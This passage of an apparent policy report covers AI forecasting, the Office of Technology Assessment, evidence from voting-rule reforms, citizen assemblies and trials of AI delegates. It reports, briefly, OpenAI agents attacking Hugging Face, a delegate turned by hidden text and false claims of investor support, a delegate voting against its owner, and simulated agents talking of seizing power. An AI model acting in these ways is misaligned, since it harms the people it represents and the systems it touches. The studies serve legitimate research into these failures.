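The results are much weaker evidence about whether to trust the same people on danger or regulation. Chief executives can attract investors by predicting rapid progress but risk lawsuits if they predict that their company's product will hurt people, so they could easily be accurate about progress and too reassuring about harm. Todd's scores also cover a single period of rapid progress. When AI advances faster than expected, almost every question favours the people who predicted fast progress, so someone who always predicts it will score well until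 progress slows.

A shorter-range forecasting exercise gave more encouraging results. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts for several AI tests in 2025 were mostly close to the actual scores. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking ability, where AI scored 20 percentage points above the median forecast.

People also tend to be too sure of their forecasts. Carlini, a computer security researcher, asked readers for ranges they were 90 percent confident would contain the right answer. On one question, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half of them could be right. An official who hears a confident prediction about AI should probably allow for a wider range of outcomes in both directions.

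Governments could ask companies to file private forecasts of how their next models will perform on dangerous tasks, and ask outside experts the same questions. Since nearly everyone has underestimated AI, one low forecast would not be suspicious. But a company should forecast more accurately than outsiders because it knows more about the model. If its forecasts of danger were repeatedly lower and less accurate than the outsiders' forecasts, officials would have good reason to discount its reassurances.

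AI may soon supply many of these forecasts. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a leading forecasting competition, for the first time. But policymakers usually need answers to conditional questions, such as how much a testing law would reduce accidents. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems did significantly worse on such questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. They have probably improved since, but the institute is still measuring by how much.

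### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress once had its own experts to interpret such evidence. It created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because the president's agencies knew far more about technology than legislators did. A board of six Democrats and six Republicans, half from each chamber, oversaw the office. Its staff consulted outside specialists with competing views and usually set out several policy options without recommending one. Over 23 years, it published about 750 reports, on subjects from lie detectors to missile defence.

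In 1995, a new Republican majority in Congress stopped funding the office, which cost about $20 million a year. Supporters of the closure wanted to cut Congress's own budget first. They also argued that the reports took too long and repeated work done elsewhere, and some Republicans thought the office favoured Democrats. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so restoring its funding would be enough to revive it. A House committee approved $6 million for this in 2019, but Congress never provided the money.

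The case for revival is stronger now that a few companies employ so many of the experts. A legislator who wants to know whether an AI bill's definition of an incident makes sense could ask congressional staff instead of a lobbyist. Staff who stayed for years could also keep a record of which experts and companies had been right.

Opponents can point out that Congress already has much of this. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, expanded its technology assessment team in 2019. That year, the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening existing bodies instead of reviving the old office. A more serious problem is that studies could be too slow to keep up with AI. Many of the old reports took more than a year, and a study of AI agents begun in mid-2025 and published a year later would have missed the Hugging Face attack.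 Without access to unreleased models, the new staff would also depend on the same company reports as everyone else.

A revived office would be most useful if it worked differently from the old one, by issuing short updates, getting access to outside evaluators' full reports and visiting legislators before important votes. Legislators in the field experiments learned more from people who came to brief them than from a website they had to look up. The office would also need protection from the next change of majority. Its predecessor's board was divided equally between the parties, but a new majority still closed it after one election. Funding the office several years in advance would make closing it harder, though Congress could still take the money back.

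## What happened where voting rules changed

A new voting rule could change AI policy by putting different people in office or by changing how the same people behave in office. Ballot records are good evidence about who wins, because researchers can recount the same ballots under another rule. Effects on how winners behave and which laws they pass are harder to measure, because places that adopt a reform may have been unusual before they adopted it.

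### Alaska's first ranked-choice election

In 2020, Alaskans narrowly voted to replace party primaries with a single primary open to all candidates. The top four advance to a general election, where voters rank them. The state first used ranked choice in August 2022, in a special election for its only seat in the US House of Representatives. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, ran against two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) lists the ballots.

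| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | – | 27,070 | 15,478 | 11,262 | 53,810 |
| Palin | 34,078 | – | 3,659 | 21,237 | 58,974 |
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,647 | – | 23,733 | 75,787 |

Begich had the fewest first choices and was eliminated, and Peltola then beat Palin by about 91,300 votes to 86,000. Begich's elimination was a centre squeeze, because on these ballots he was the Condorcet winner and would have beaten Palin by about 101,200 to 63,600 and Peltola by about 87,900 to 79,400. (Graham-Squire and McCune's text gives Begich 93,052 votes against Peltola, which doesn't match their table.)

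If 5,400 of the Palin supporters who ranked Begich second had stayed at home, they would have got a result they preferred, because Palin would have been eliminated first and Begich would have beaten Peltola. Peltola could also have lost by gaining votes. If 6,000 people who ranked only Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have been eliminated first and Begich would have won.

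Republicans blamed the new rule. Senator Tom Cotton complained that a Democrat had won even though 60 percent of voters had chosen a Republican (Reason, *Alaska Keeps Ranked Choice Voting by Razor-Thin Margin*, 2024). But only half of Begich's supporters ranked Palin second. Peltola also had the most first choices, so plurality voting would have elected her too if people had voted for their favourites. Ranked choice therefore didn't create the problem, although it failed to solve it. *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (Clelland, 2023) estimates that Peltola would probably have won under approval voting as well, but that Begich would almost certainly have won under STAR.

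The same three candidates ran again that November, which gave Palin's supporters a chance to switch to Begich. Few seem to have done so, and Palin again finished ahead of him. By then Peltola had gained enough support to be the Condorcet winner herself. Begich took the seat from her in 2024.

### How often ranked choice goes wrong

Graham-Squire and McCune searched the ballots from 182 American ranked-choice elections for each of the problems that theorists warn about. They chose elections in which no candidate had a majority of first choices.

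| Problem | Elections affected |
|---|---|
| The Condorcet winner lost | 2 |
| Removing a losing candidate would have changed the winner | 3 |
| The winner would have lost with more support | 3 |
| A losing candidate would have won with less support | 2 |
| Some voters would have done better by not voting | 1 |
| Some voters would have done better by putting a compromise candidate first | 7 |
| The winner ended up with less than half of all ballots cast | 95 |

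Apart from the last problem, these failures affected only eight elections. The rate would be even lower if the count included elections won outright on first choices. The search may have missed some failures, because no known test finds every case in which more support would hurt a candidate.

Elections without a Condorcet winner, where the cycles that trouble theorists occur, are also rare. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, found two among 538 American elections, 14 among 1,070 Scottish council elections and none among 328 Australian ones, which is fewer than 1 percent of the total.

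Ranked choice also does not often elect a very unpopular candidate. In *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, McCune and Wilson (2026) defined the weakest of three candidates in four ways, including as the one with the most last-place votes. In most of their models, ranked choice elected that candidate at most 5 percent of the time. The risk was much higher when voters were extremely polarised, but low in real elections.

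Quinn's simulated elections had a centre squeeze about 9 percent of the time, far more often than these real elections. His simulated voters may be unrealistic. Real compromise candidates may also decide not to run because they see that they have too few devoted supporters, in which case the ballots would understate the problem.

Even one failure can lead a city to drop a voting rule. In the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, Andy Montroll would have beaten each of his rivals one against one, but he was eliminated before the last round and Bob Kiss won. The city then repealed ranked choice, though it has since brought it back. Plurality would have done worse by the same standard. It would have elected Kurt Wright, who had the most first choices but, according to the ballots, would have lost to Montroll by about 4,600 to 3,700 and to Kiss by about 4,300 to 4,100.

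Many ballots stop counting before the last round because they rank neither finalist. Some voters choose to rank only one or two candidates, and some cities limit how many they can rank. Where voters couldn't rank the whole field, 57 of 72 winners fell short of half the ballots cast, compared with 38 of 110 elsewhere. In one San Francisco district in 2010, the winner finished with 24.3 percent of the ballots cast. Letting people rank more candidates would help, but it can't produce a majority if most voters don't care who wins once their favourite is eliminated.

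New York City began using ranked choice voting in its party primaries in 2021 and lets voters rank up to five candidates. In that year's Democratic primary for mayor, Eric Adams beat Kathryn Garcia by about 7,200 votes, while around 140,000 ballots ranked neither of them. If more of those voters had ranked a finalist, Garcia might have won, but Adams might equally have won by more.

### How often the winner changes

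Ranked choice voting rarely elects someone other than the candidate with the most first choices, according to The Independent's *Voters rejected historic election reforms across the US*. Maine was an exception in 2018, the first year the state used the rule for Congress. Bruce Poliquin, the Republican incumbent, led by about 2,000 first choices, but Jared Golden, a Democrat, won by about 3,500 votes after officials counted the next choices of people who had voted for two independents. In a San Francisco district in 2020, Joel Engardio led Myrna Melgar by about 2,500 votes when three candidates were left, but lost to her by about 2,200.

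These comparisons assume that people would vote for their favourites under plurality. Some of Maine's independents would probably have voted for a major candidate if they could pick only one candidate, so Golden might have won under the old rule too.

Lower rankings did not affect who won Alaska's November 2026 races for US Senate and governor, because both winners had a majority of first choices. In the Senate race, an independent named Dan Sullivan ran against Peltola and the Republican incumbent, also named Dan Sullivan. WXXI News' *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice voting, top-four primaries* (2026) reports allegations, which Democrats denied, that they had recruited the independent to split the Republican vote. Ranked choice should make that tactic less effective, because a confused Republican can rank both Sullivans. According to The Nome Nugget's *Alaska certifies midterm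 election, Sullivan concedes Senate race*, Peltola won with 50.14 percent of first choices, and the two Sullivans together had 47.43 percent.

Parties still try to narrow the field before voters rank the candidates. KYUK's *Early results show Alaskans rejecting repeal of ranked choice voting* (2026) reports that Tom Begich, a Democrat, withdrew from the race for governor after coming second in the primary. The Los Angeles Times' *Alaska voters reject ballot measure seeking to repeal open primaries* (2026) describes pressure on lower-placed candidates to drop out. Voters no longer have to coordinate on their own, but party leaders evidently don't trust them to rank every candidate on their side.

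### Approval voting in Fargo and St. Louis

Fargo, North Dakota, adopted approval voting because candidates were winning city elections with so little support. In 2016, 11 people ran for two seats on the city commission. MPR News' *Lawmakers scrapped Fargo's novel voting system* (2026) reports that the winners had 15 and 16 percent of the vote, while testimony in the North Dakota Legislature file on the later ban gives 30.4 and 28.1 percent. The figures probably differ mostly because each voter had two votes, so a candidate's share of voters was about twice their share of votes. More than 63 percent of voters approved the change in 2018.

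St. Louis, Missouri, uses approval voting in a nonpartisan primary that sends two candidates to a runoff. The figures below come from several pages on the website approval.vote, including *St. Louis, MO Mayor* (2025) and *Fargo, ND City Commissioner* (2024).

| Election | Named candidates | Approvals per ballot | Share approving the top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| St. Louis mayor, 2021 primary | 4 | 1.6 | 57.0% and 46.4% |
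| Fargo mayor, 2022 | 7 | 1.6 | 64.6% and 32.1% |
| Fargo commission, 2024 (two seats) | 7 | 2.2 | 46.3% and 44.5% |
| St. Louis mayor, 2025 primary | 4 | 1.4 | 68.2% and 33.2% |
| St. Louis comptroller, 2025 primary | 3 | 1.2 | 49.6% and 48.0% |

Most voters made little use of their new freedom to approve extra candidates. In Fargo's 2024 race for two seats, voters approved hardly more than the two candidates the old rule allowed. The Center for Election Science's *Fargo's second approval voting election runs smoothly* gives an even lower figure for the 2022 mayoral race, 1.37 approvals per ballot, presumably because it counted more ballots.

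In the 2025 St. Louis mayoral primary, 67.2 percent of voters approved only one candidate. Widespread single approvals could make approval voting little different from plurality, but most supporters of the two weaker candidates also approved a strong one, which prevents vote-splitting. About six in ten people who approved Cara Spencer or the incumbent, Tishaura Jones, approved nobody else, compared with only 15.6 percent of those who approved Michael Butler, who finished third.

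Approval voting still didn't change who finished first. About 14,600 people approved only Spencer, while 11,612 approved Jones at all, so Spencer would also have led under plurality as long as everyone voted for somebody they approved. The 2021 result is harder to judge. Jones had lost the 2017 Democratic primary by 30 percent to 32 in a field of seven. In 2021 she led under approval voting and became mayor, but her opponents had changed and the city had dropped party primaries.

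No one can check how often approval voting fails to elect a Condorcet winner in these cities, because a ballot that approves two candidates doesn't record which one the voter prefers. The low number of reported failures under approval voting is therefore no evidence that it does better than ranked choice.

### North Dakota's ban

State legislators ended Fargo's use of approval voting in 2025 by banning the method. Ben Koppelman, the Republican who sponsored the ban, told MPR News that approval voting elects candidates who "pander to the middle" and hide their real beliefs. Supporters would describe the same effect as broad appeal. Koppelman also argued that all North Dakotans should have the same voting rights. *Approval Voting* reports that a Republican governor vetoed an earlier ban in 2023 as state overreach, but his successor signed this one, saying that voters needed a consistent system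 across the state.

Fargo's mayor, Tim Mahoney, opposed a related bill in written testimony, saying that three elections had passed without voter concerns or confusion (Mahoney, 2025). He had won one of those elections, so he was not a neutral judge.

Fargo returned to plurality voting in June 2026. The five candidates for mayor were broadly two conservatives, two liberals and a moderate. Before the election, the political scientist Andrew Eggers told MPR News that a candidate with little support could well win such a crowded race. Josh Boschee won, according to Prairie Public's *D'Ya NoDak* (2026). Plurality ballots can't show whether another candidate had broader support.

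### Reform at the ballot box

Voters have rejected most recent proposals to change how states vote. For the November 2024 elections, reformers raised about $110 million for statewide measures, far more than their opponents. Measures for ranked choice, open primaries or both failed in Arizona, Colorado, Idaho, Montana, Nevada, Oregon and South Dakota. Reason's *Ranked Choice Voting Initiatives Massively Fail* (2024) lists early counts ranging from 52–48 against one of Montana's measures to 69–31 against Idaho's. Missouri's voters banned ranked choice, with an exception for city elections in St. Louis, while Washington, D.C., adopted ranked choice. Alaskans kept their ranked choice system by 743 votes out of more than 300,000, according to KTOO's *The recount is over. Alaska will keep ranked choice voting* (2024).

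Two statewide votes in November 2026 had similar results. Alaskans rejected another attempt at repeal, with about 53.5 percent against it when the Associated Press called the result. The campaign to keep the system had raised $10.4 million by late October, and the campaign for repeal had raised nearly $2.6 million. The measure would also have repealed rules requiring disclosure of who pays for political campaigns, so some people may have voted against it for that reason alone.

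Massachusetts voters rejected a top-two primary, in which the two leading candidates advance to the general election regardless of party. NEPM's *What you need to know about Question 3* (2026) reports that supporters had spent $4 million and opponents about $50,000. Supporters said that many general elections in the state offer only one candidate, while opponents said the change would limit every general election to two candidates.

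State legislatures have banned ranked-choice voting faster than voters have adopted it. Six states banned it in 2024 and another six in 2025. Indiana became the 18th state with a ban in February 2026, and Ohio the 19th in March, according to Ballotpedia's *Ohio becomes second state this year to ban ranked-choice voting*. Most states that banned it in 2025 had Republican governments, but Ballotpedia's *State of Election Administration Legislation 2025 Mid Year Report* (2025) notes that the Democratic governor of Kansas also signed a ban. Maine's highest court blocked an attempt to extend ranked choice to more elections, according to a column in TheBlaze by an opponent of the system.

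Reformers have done better in cities. In 2022, Portland, Oregon, adopted a form of proportional representation in which voters rank candidates and each of four districts elects three councillors. *The Democracy Reforms Coming to Cascadia* (Lee, 2022) reports that three quarters of Seattle voters preferred ranked choice to approval voting when they had to choose between the two reforms that year.

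These results weaken Blend's argument that donors can start with cities and work up to national elections. Campaign spending has often failed to win statewide votes, and Fargo, the first American city to adopt approval voting, lost it when the state banned it. Bans also make the effects of reform harder to study, because fewer places can try it.

### Do the winners behave differently?

Coalitions of both parties ran chambers of Alaska's legislature before the state changed its voting system. One had run the House since 2017, and another ran the Senate from 2007 to 2012. The Senate formed a new one after the 2022 election, the first under the new system, and supporters say the system has moderated the legislature. But Alaska's politicians may be more willing than most to work across party lines, which could also be why Alaskans adopted the system.

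The open primary may matter more than the rankings. Lisa Murkowski, a moderate Republican senator, lost her party's primary in 2010 and kept her seat only as a write-in candidate. In 2022 she didn't need to win a Republican primary. She narrowly led on first choices in the general election, so she would probably have won it under plurality too. KYUK reports that both sides of the repeal campaign agreed that the open primary makes moderates like Murkowski harder to remove. A senator who knows this can defy party leaders more often.

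Studies of top-two primaries, which are open to all voters, are less encouraging. Just before California's first top-two primary in 2012, Ahler, Citrin and Lenz randomly gave some voters the new ballot and others the old party ballot. In *Do Open Primaries Improve Representation?* (2016), they report that moderate candidates for Congress and the state senate did no better on the new ballot, because voters couldn't tell which candidates were moderate.

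In *Has the Top Two Primary Elected More Moderates?*, McGhee and Shor (2017) compared how legislators in California and Washington voted before and after each state adopted the top-two primary. They found more evidence of moderation in California than in Washington. But California had also changed its term limits and handed redistricting to an independent commission, and these changes may explain part of the difference. Only Alaska uses a top-four primary statewide, so the effects of that system are even harder to separate from those of other features of the state.

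The evidence that ranked choice makes campaigns friendlier comes mainly from surveys. *Campaign civility under preferential and plurality voting* (Donovan, Tolbert and Gracey, 2016) found that people in cities with ranked choice were more satisfied with how candidates behaved and saw less negative campaigning than people in similar cities without it. The cities weren't chosen at random, and respondents can also see a campaign as polite because it was dull. Candidates sometimes cooperate in ways that would make little sense under plurality voting. In New York's 2025 mayoral primary, Zohran Mamdani and Brad Lander each asked their supporters to rank the other second.

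The effect of ranked choice voting on turnout depends on what it replaces. *Voter Participation with Ranked Choice Voting in the United States* (Kimball and Anthony, 2016) compared cities that adopted it with similar cities that didn't. Ranked choice avoided the large fall in turnout that often occurs between a primary and a runoff, but otherwise had little effect. The political scientist Jason McDaniel later compared mayoral elections and estimated that turnout fell by about 3 to 5 percentage points after cities adopted ranked choice.

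More complicated ballots lead to more mistakes. In *Ballot Marking Errors in Ranked-Choice Voting*, Pettigrew and Radley (2023) found that about 4.8 percent of voters in a typical ranked-choice race marked the ballot incorrectly, for example by giving two candidates the same rank. Most of those votes still counted, but officials were about ten times as likely to reject a vote because of a marking error in a ranked-choice race as in an ordinary one. Rejections were rare in both, so the difference would change the result only in a very close election.

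### Proportional representation and long-term policy

Changing how a country elects its parliament is a much larger reform than changing how a city elects its mayor. Climate policy is the usual test of whether proportional representation leads to better long-term policy, because voters pay now for benefits that mostly arrive decades later.

Finnegan (2022), in *Institutions, Climate Change, and the Foundations of Long-Term Policymaking*, compared rich democracies and found that governments were more willing to impose the costs of climate policy in countries with both proportional representation and regular bargaining between government, business and unions. Under plurality voting, a governing party that loses a few votes can lose many seats and be put out of office. Under proportional representation, it loses fewer seats and may stay in a coalition, so it has less to fear from raising fuel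 taxes.

That explanation applies less well to AI safety, because most voters already say they want AI rules, whereas fuel taxes are unpopular. Protecting politicians from angry voters makes it easier for them to pass unpopular precautions, but also to ignore popular ones. Proportional representation might still help by letting a small party win seats by campaigning on AI safety and demand action as a condition of joining a coalition.

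It is also hard to separate the effects of a voting rule from those of the society that chose it. Many countries with proportional representation also have strong unions, high taxes and a long habit of compromise, any of which could lead to stricter climate policy. Countries that switched rules are a better test, but there are few. New Zealand moved from plurality to a proportional system in 1996 and passed a law in 2019 to cut its net carbon emissions to zero by 2050. It modelled that law partly on Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, which a parliament elected by plurality had passed almost unanimously.

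No study appears to have tested whether a voting rule affects AI policy, and the contrast between the European Union and the United States is weak evidence that it does. Europeans elect the European Parliament by proportional representation, and it approved the AI Act, while the US Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI. But the European Union also regulates chemicals, food and personal data more strictly than the United States does, so the difference may not be due to voting rules. California and New York have also passed laws on frontier AI, though neither elects its legislature by proportional representation.

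The voting rule could still decide a single close race. New York City uses ranked choice only for city offices, so the congressional primary that Alex Bores lost in 2026 was a plurality election. He finished four points behind Micah Lasher, and the other candidates shared about 26 percent of the vote. If all of those candidates' voters had ranked Bores or Lasher next, Bores would have needed about 58 percent of them to win. Plurality ballots don't record second choices, so nobody knows whether that many preferred him.

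## Trials of citizen panels and AI delegates

Under every voting rule, people still have to choose between candidates they have had little time to study. Some reformers want to give a small group of citizens the time to study a question on everyone's behalf. Others want to give every citizen an AI system that studies it for them.

### Choosing citizens by lot

The organisers of a mini-public pick its members by lottery. This should produce a group that resembles the public, and no party or donor can influence who gets in. But most people who are invited decline.

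EPFL, a Swiss technical university, held a citizens' assembly on AI in November 2025. According to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses in French-speaking Switzerland. Of the 734 people who completed the questionnaire, 177 were willing to attend for four days. The organisers then drew 40 participants in a weighted lottery, which gave better odds to volunteers from groups that would otherwise have been underrepresented.

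| | Answered (734) | Willing to attend (177) | Took part (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Right-wing (8 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| From Vaud, EPFL's home canton | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

Only 2.5 percent of the people invited were willing to spend two weekends discussing AI. The lottery could adjust for education and politics because the questionnaire covered them, but not for whatever made these people willing to take part.

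The assembly produced 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, an independent audit body and a tax on AI providers that cause lasting job losses. Participants left with a more favourable view of AI, though there was no control group.

Organisers can influence a mini-public through their choice of questions and speakers. An EPFL professor gave the assembly's introductory lecture and spoke again the next day. The citizens later called for long-term funding of AI research and named EPFL as a possible recipient, though they may well have wanted the funding anyway. They rated the organisers as very neutral, but participants can't easily notice an argument that nobody presented to them.

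### Deliberative polls on AI

A deliberative poll is usually larger than an assembly and ends with a survey instead of joint recommendations. Participants answer a survey, read arguments for and against proposals, discuss them in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. A control group answers both surveys without the discussion.

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University held a community forum on how AI chatbots should behave. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people took part in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, with 1,108 more in control groups. The polling firm YouGov recruited them from panels that people had chosen to join, so participants were not selected by a true lottery. About 9 percent of the people YouGov interviewed took part.

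The results compare participants with controls on 36 proposals in each of four countries, for a total of 144 comparisons. The change in opinion differed significantly between the two groups in 30 of these, whereas chance alone would produce about seven, so discussion clearly changed some opinions. The largest effect was in Brazil, where support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user started at 5.1 and fell by 1.1 points relative to the control group.

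The American control group, which held no discussions, became 0.58 points less willing to let AI assistants give offensive answers. Without this comparison, a similar change among participants would have looked like an effect of the discussion.

Stanford FSI's *People Shaping AI* describes a later forum that asked 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents. Six companies took part, including Meta and Microsoft. Participants liked agents for low-risk tasks. They were wary of using them for medical or financial tasks, but more open to this if a person had to approve the final step.

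### What happened to the recommendations

Organisers have been better at collecting informed opinions on AI than at getting anyone to act on them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists what participants wanted but doesn't list any product that Meta changed as a result. The companies also asked how their products should behave, while a government might have asked whether to restrict those products.

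A poll on an actual law had no obvious effect either. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 event at which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's AI Act. Seven months later, the state replaced the Act with a weaker law. Colorado's legislators may have read the results, but nothing obliged them to respond. With only 52 people, the Colorado sample also had a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which made its results easy to dismiss.

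Mini-publics have had more influence when a government agreed to consider their advice and voters had the final say. After a citizens' assembly recommended changing Ireland's abortion law, voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. Ireland has moved more slowly on AI. A parliamentary committee's first report included a citizens' assembly on AI among its 85 proposals, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. The committee repeated the recommendation in June 2026, and Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes its vice chair urging the government to act.

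A referendum also answers part of the objection that mini-publics lack legitimacy. Voters can't remove a panel they never elected, and panel members who have studied a subject for four days may reach a conclusion that other citizens reject. If the panel only advises and the public decides, voters can reject the panel's advice, but the decision again depends on people who have no time to study the subject.

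*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that assemblies can develop rules about safety and responsibility but are badly suited to diagnosing technical failures, which takes specialist knowledge and may involve dangerous information. For example, forty citizens could hardly have worked out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but they could sensibly have discussed how soon a company should have to tell the public about such an attack.

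### Letting juries elect officials

Supporters of election by jury, such as the score voting advocate Clay Shentrup, would let mini-publics choose politicians. A randomly selected group of citizens would study the candidates' records, question the candidates, discuss what they had heard and then vote on behalf of the whole electorate.

Having a jury choose between candidates would greatly weaken the case for rational ignorance. In the earlier example, reading about the candidates' AI policies was worth two cents to a voter. On a jury of 101 whose other members are each equally likely to vote either way, a juror has about an 8 percent chance of casting the deciding vote, so the same reading is worth about $160. Politicians would also have to expect someone to read their record on AI, which would increase the electoral reward for doing what voters want.

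However, a small jury can misrepresent the public by chance. If 55 percent of the public would prefer a candidate after studying the race, a random jury of 101 would reject that candidate about 16 percent of the time. With 1,001 jurors, the risk falls below 0.1 percent, but each juror's chance of deciding the result falls to about 2.5 percent.

A jury of 101 people is also much easier to bribe or threaten than an electorate. The jurors would need protection from lobbyists, and somebody would have to choose the information they see. Everyone else would lose their vote, which many people value even if it almost never changes the result.

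Supporters of having juries elect legislators cite ancient Athens, which filled many offices by lot, and Michigan, where a citizens' commission draws the electoral districts. Neither example involves a jury electing a legislature. A city could try the method for one council seat before anyone relied on it for national AI policy.

### AI as a mediator

Good discussion usually needs a moderator and a small group, which makes it expensive. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested whether AI could do some of the moderator's work. They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

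Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question. A language model drafted several statements meant to express the group's common ground, and another model predicted how each member would rank them. The system showed the group the statement with the best predicted rankings overall. Members then criticised it, and the system wrote a revised version.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. In one comparison, participants preferred the AI's statement to one by a human mediator 56 percent of the time. Groups were also less divided afterwards, and the researchers replicated the main findings with a representative British sample. But the human mediators were ordinary participants assigned to the role, so the result doesn't show that AI mediates better than a professional. The system also didn't check facts, so a group could agree on a false statement about AI risk.

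A system that looks for agreement may find it only on statements with little content. *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, by Low and Duys, describes this problem in Habermolt, a public platform they built in 2026 on which AI agents represent people who are absent. Its ranking method favoured bland statements that nobody objected to. A statement such as "AI companies should act responsibly" might easily rank first, but it would give a legislator nothing to put in a bill.

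AI can also help more people take part. Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites Engaged California, a state programme that first asked residents about rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. AI can sort thousands of such responses by theme without losing minority views. Stanford's online polls already use software that manages the speaking queue and encourages quiet people to talk. Still, as *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* points out, the evidence that moderated discussion reduces polarisation came from face-to-face meetings.

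Using AI to help run panels could discourage some people from taking part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 Germans for *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation* and found an "AI penalty" in which people were less willing to join a discussion that AI helped to run and expected it to be worse. If people who distrust AI stay away, a panel on AI policy will lack the views it most needs to hear.

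### A delegate for every citizen

The most ambitious proposal for AI delegates, *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025), would give one to every citizen. Each delegate would learn its owner's views, then read and vote on every bill, and the owner could step in at any time.

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders suggest a more gradual approach in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a book excerpt. Their proxy would answer a ballot question when it was confident of the voter's view and otherwise ask the voter. Voters could then decide hundreds of questions separately instead of choosing between two bundles of policies.

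Schneier and Sanders also warn that if AI delegates argue on people's behalf, those people may stop developing their own views and start believing their delegates' version of those views.

Lavi also considers the threat to privacy, since a delegate has to store its owner's political opinions, which puts the secret ballot at risk. She replies that many people already share their politics online. But choosing to post an opinion is very different from having an employer find out how you voted. Her greatest worry is that the people with the power to set up such a system would have to give that power away. She answers with a version of Pascal's wager, arguing that the system has a small chance of being adopted if someone develops it and none otherwise. This leaves out the chance that whoever develops it keeps control of it.

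The political economist Andrew Hall, who also worked on the Japanese audit of chatbots, divides the problem into three layers in Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*:

- **Information:** AI helps citizens and officials understand politics.
- **Representation:** delegates watch politicians and act for their owners.
- **Governance:** rules settle who controls the AI systems that do all this.

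Hall has consulted for Meta and for a16z crypto, an arm of the venture capital firm that helped fund Leading the Future. Even so, the results of his published trials are fairly unfavorable to AI delegates.

### Delegates that vote

Most of these trials use shareholder votes, where a mistake does less harm than in an election. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) note that small investors rarely take part in such votes. When the fund manager Vanguard let them choose a voting policy, only 2 percent signed up.

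In Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, Hall gave an AI model instructions based on the principles of ISS, a firm that advises investment funds on how to vote. The model agreed with ISS on over 90 percent of 35 real proposals. But small changes to the instructions noticeably changed the agreement rate, and Hall reported the rate that the right instructions could achieve on those same proposals.

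ECGI's *Can AI Be an Unbiased Proxy Advisor* reports less agreement in a much larger test, in which a different model matched ISS about 74 percent of the time on more than 5,000 proposals. Disagreeing with ISS isn't necessarily a mistake. The full paper, Lee and Souther's *Beyond Bias* (2026), found that the AI's and ISS's recommendations together predicted shareholders' votes better than ISS's alone.

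Hall then tried to manipulate his delegates. A personal delegate that had correctly predicted his vote changed its recommendation after he added text invisible to human readers to the proposal. The ISS version was harder to fool, but it reversed itself on one proposal after Hall added claims that major investors supported it, even though the substance was the same. Anyone drafting a ballot measure on AI could test different wordings on the most popular models before publishing it.

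Delegates also have to learn what their owners want. In Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us*, about 30 Stanford students trained delegates by talking to them. The delegates then matched the students' own votes on ten proposals 62 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Two delegates matched every vote. One of their owners had demanded the hardest possible questions, and the other had asked the AI to argue with him, but two cases are too few to show that these methods work.

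Even inaccurate delegates could sometimes get the overall result right. Suppose 60 percent of citizens support an AI testing bill and each delegate votes as its owner would 62 percent of the time, whichever side the owner is on. The bill still passes, with about 52 percent. But if the delegates represent every opponent correctly and misrepresent one in five supporters, the bill fails with 48 percent, even though 88 percent of the delegates vote as their owners would. Delegates that run on the same model are likely to share such a bias.

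A delegate's behaviour can also change as it works. Hall reports that agents given repetitive, grinding tasks were more likely to adopt the persona of an aggrieved Marxist, though he doesn't think they were conscious or rebelling. Reading council minutes and draft regulations all year is also repetitive work, and a delegate doing it may drift away from its owner's views.

These experiments mostly used models from 2025, so current models would probably represent people more accurately. They may also be harder to fool, but anyone trying to fool them can also use better models.

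### Delegates that negotiate

A legislature has to write and amend proposals as well as vote on them. Hall gave a group of AI agents different goals and a limited budget to divide, and let them write their own constitution. Over twelve sessions, the constitution grew from under 200 words to almost 10,000. The agents spent nearly all their time debating procedure and passed almost no policy.

When the students' delegates met in a similar chamber, they could pay one another for votes. Many of them paid others that already agreed with them. One voted against all of its owner's preferences, and she couldn't work out why. The delegates had learned how their owners would vote on each issue, but hardly any had learned which issues their owners cared about most, so they had little basis for a sensible trade.

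Better rules might help AI delegates work together. *Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) simulated a small country of 17 AI agents. With weak rules and open debate, the agents enacted an average of two policies over ten sessions. A charter of principles raised this to six, and adding an AI mediator raised it to nine. Language about seizing or keeping power also became much rarer. However, the charter included an instruction to put public welfare first, so part of the improvement may only mean that the agents followed instructions. Enacting more policies is also not necessarily better.

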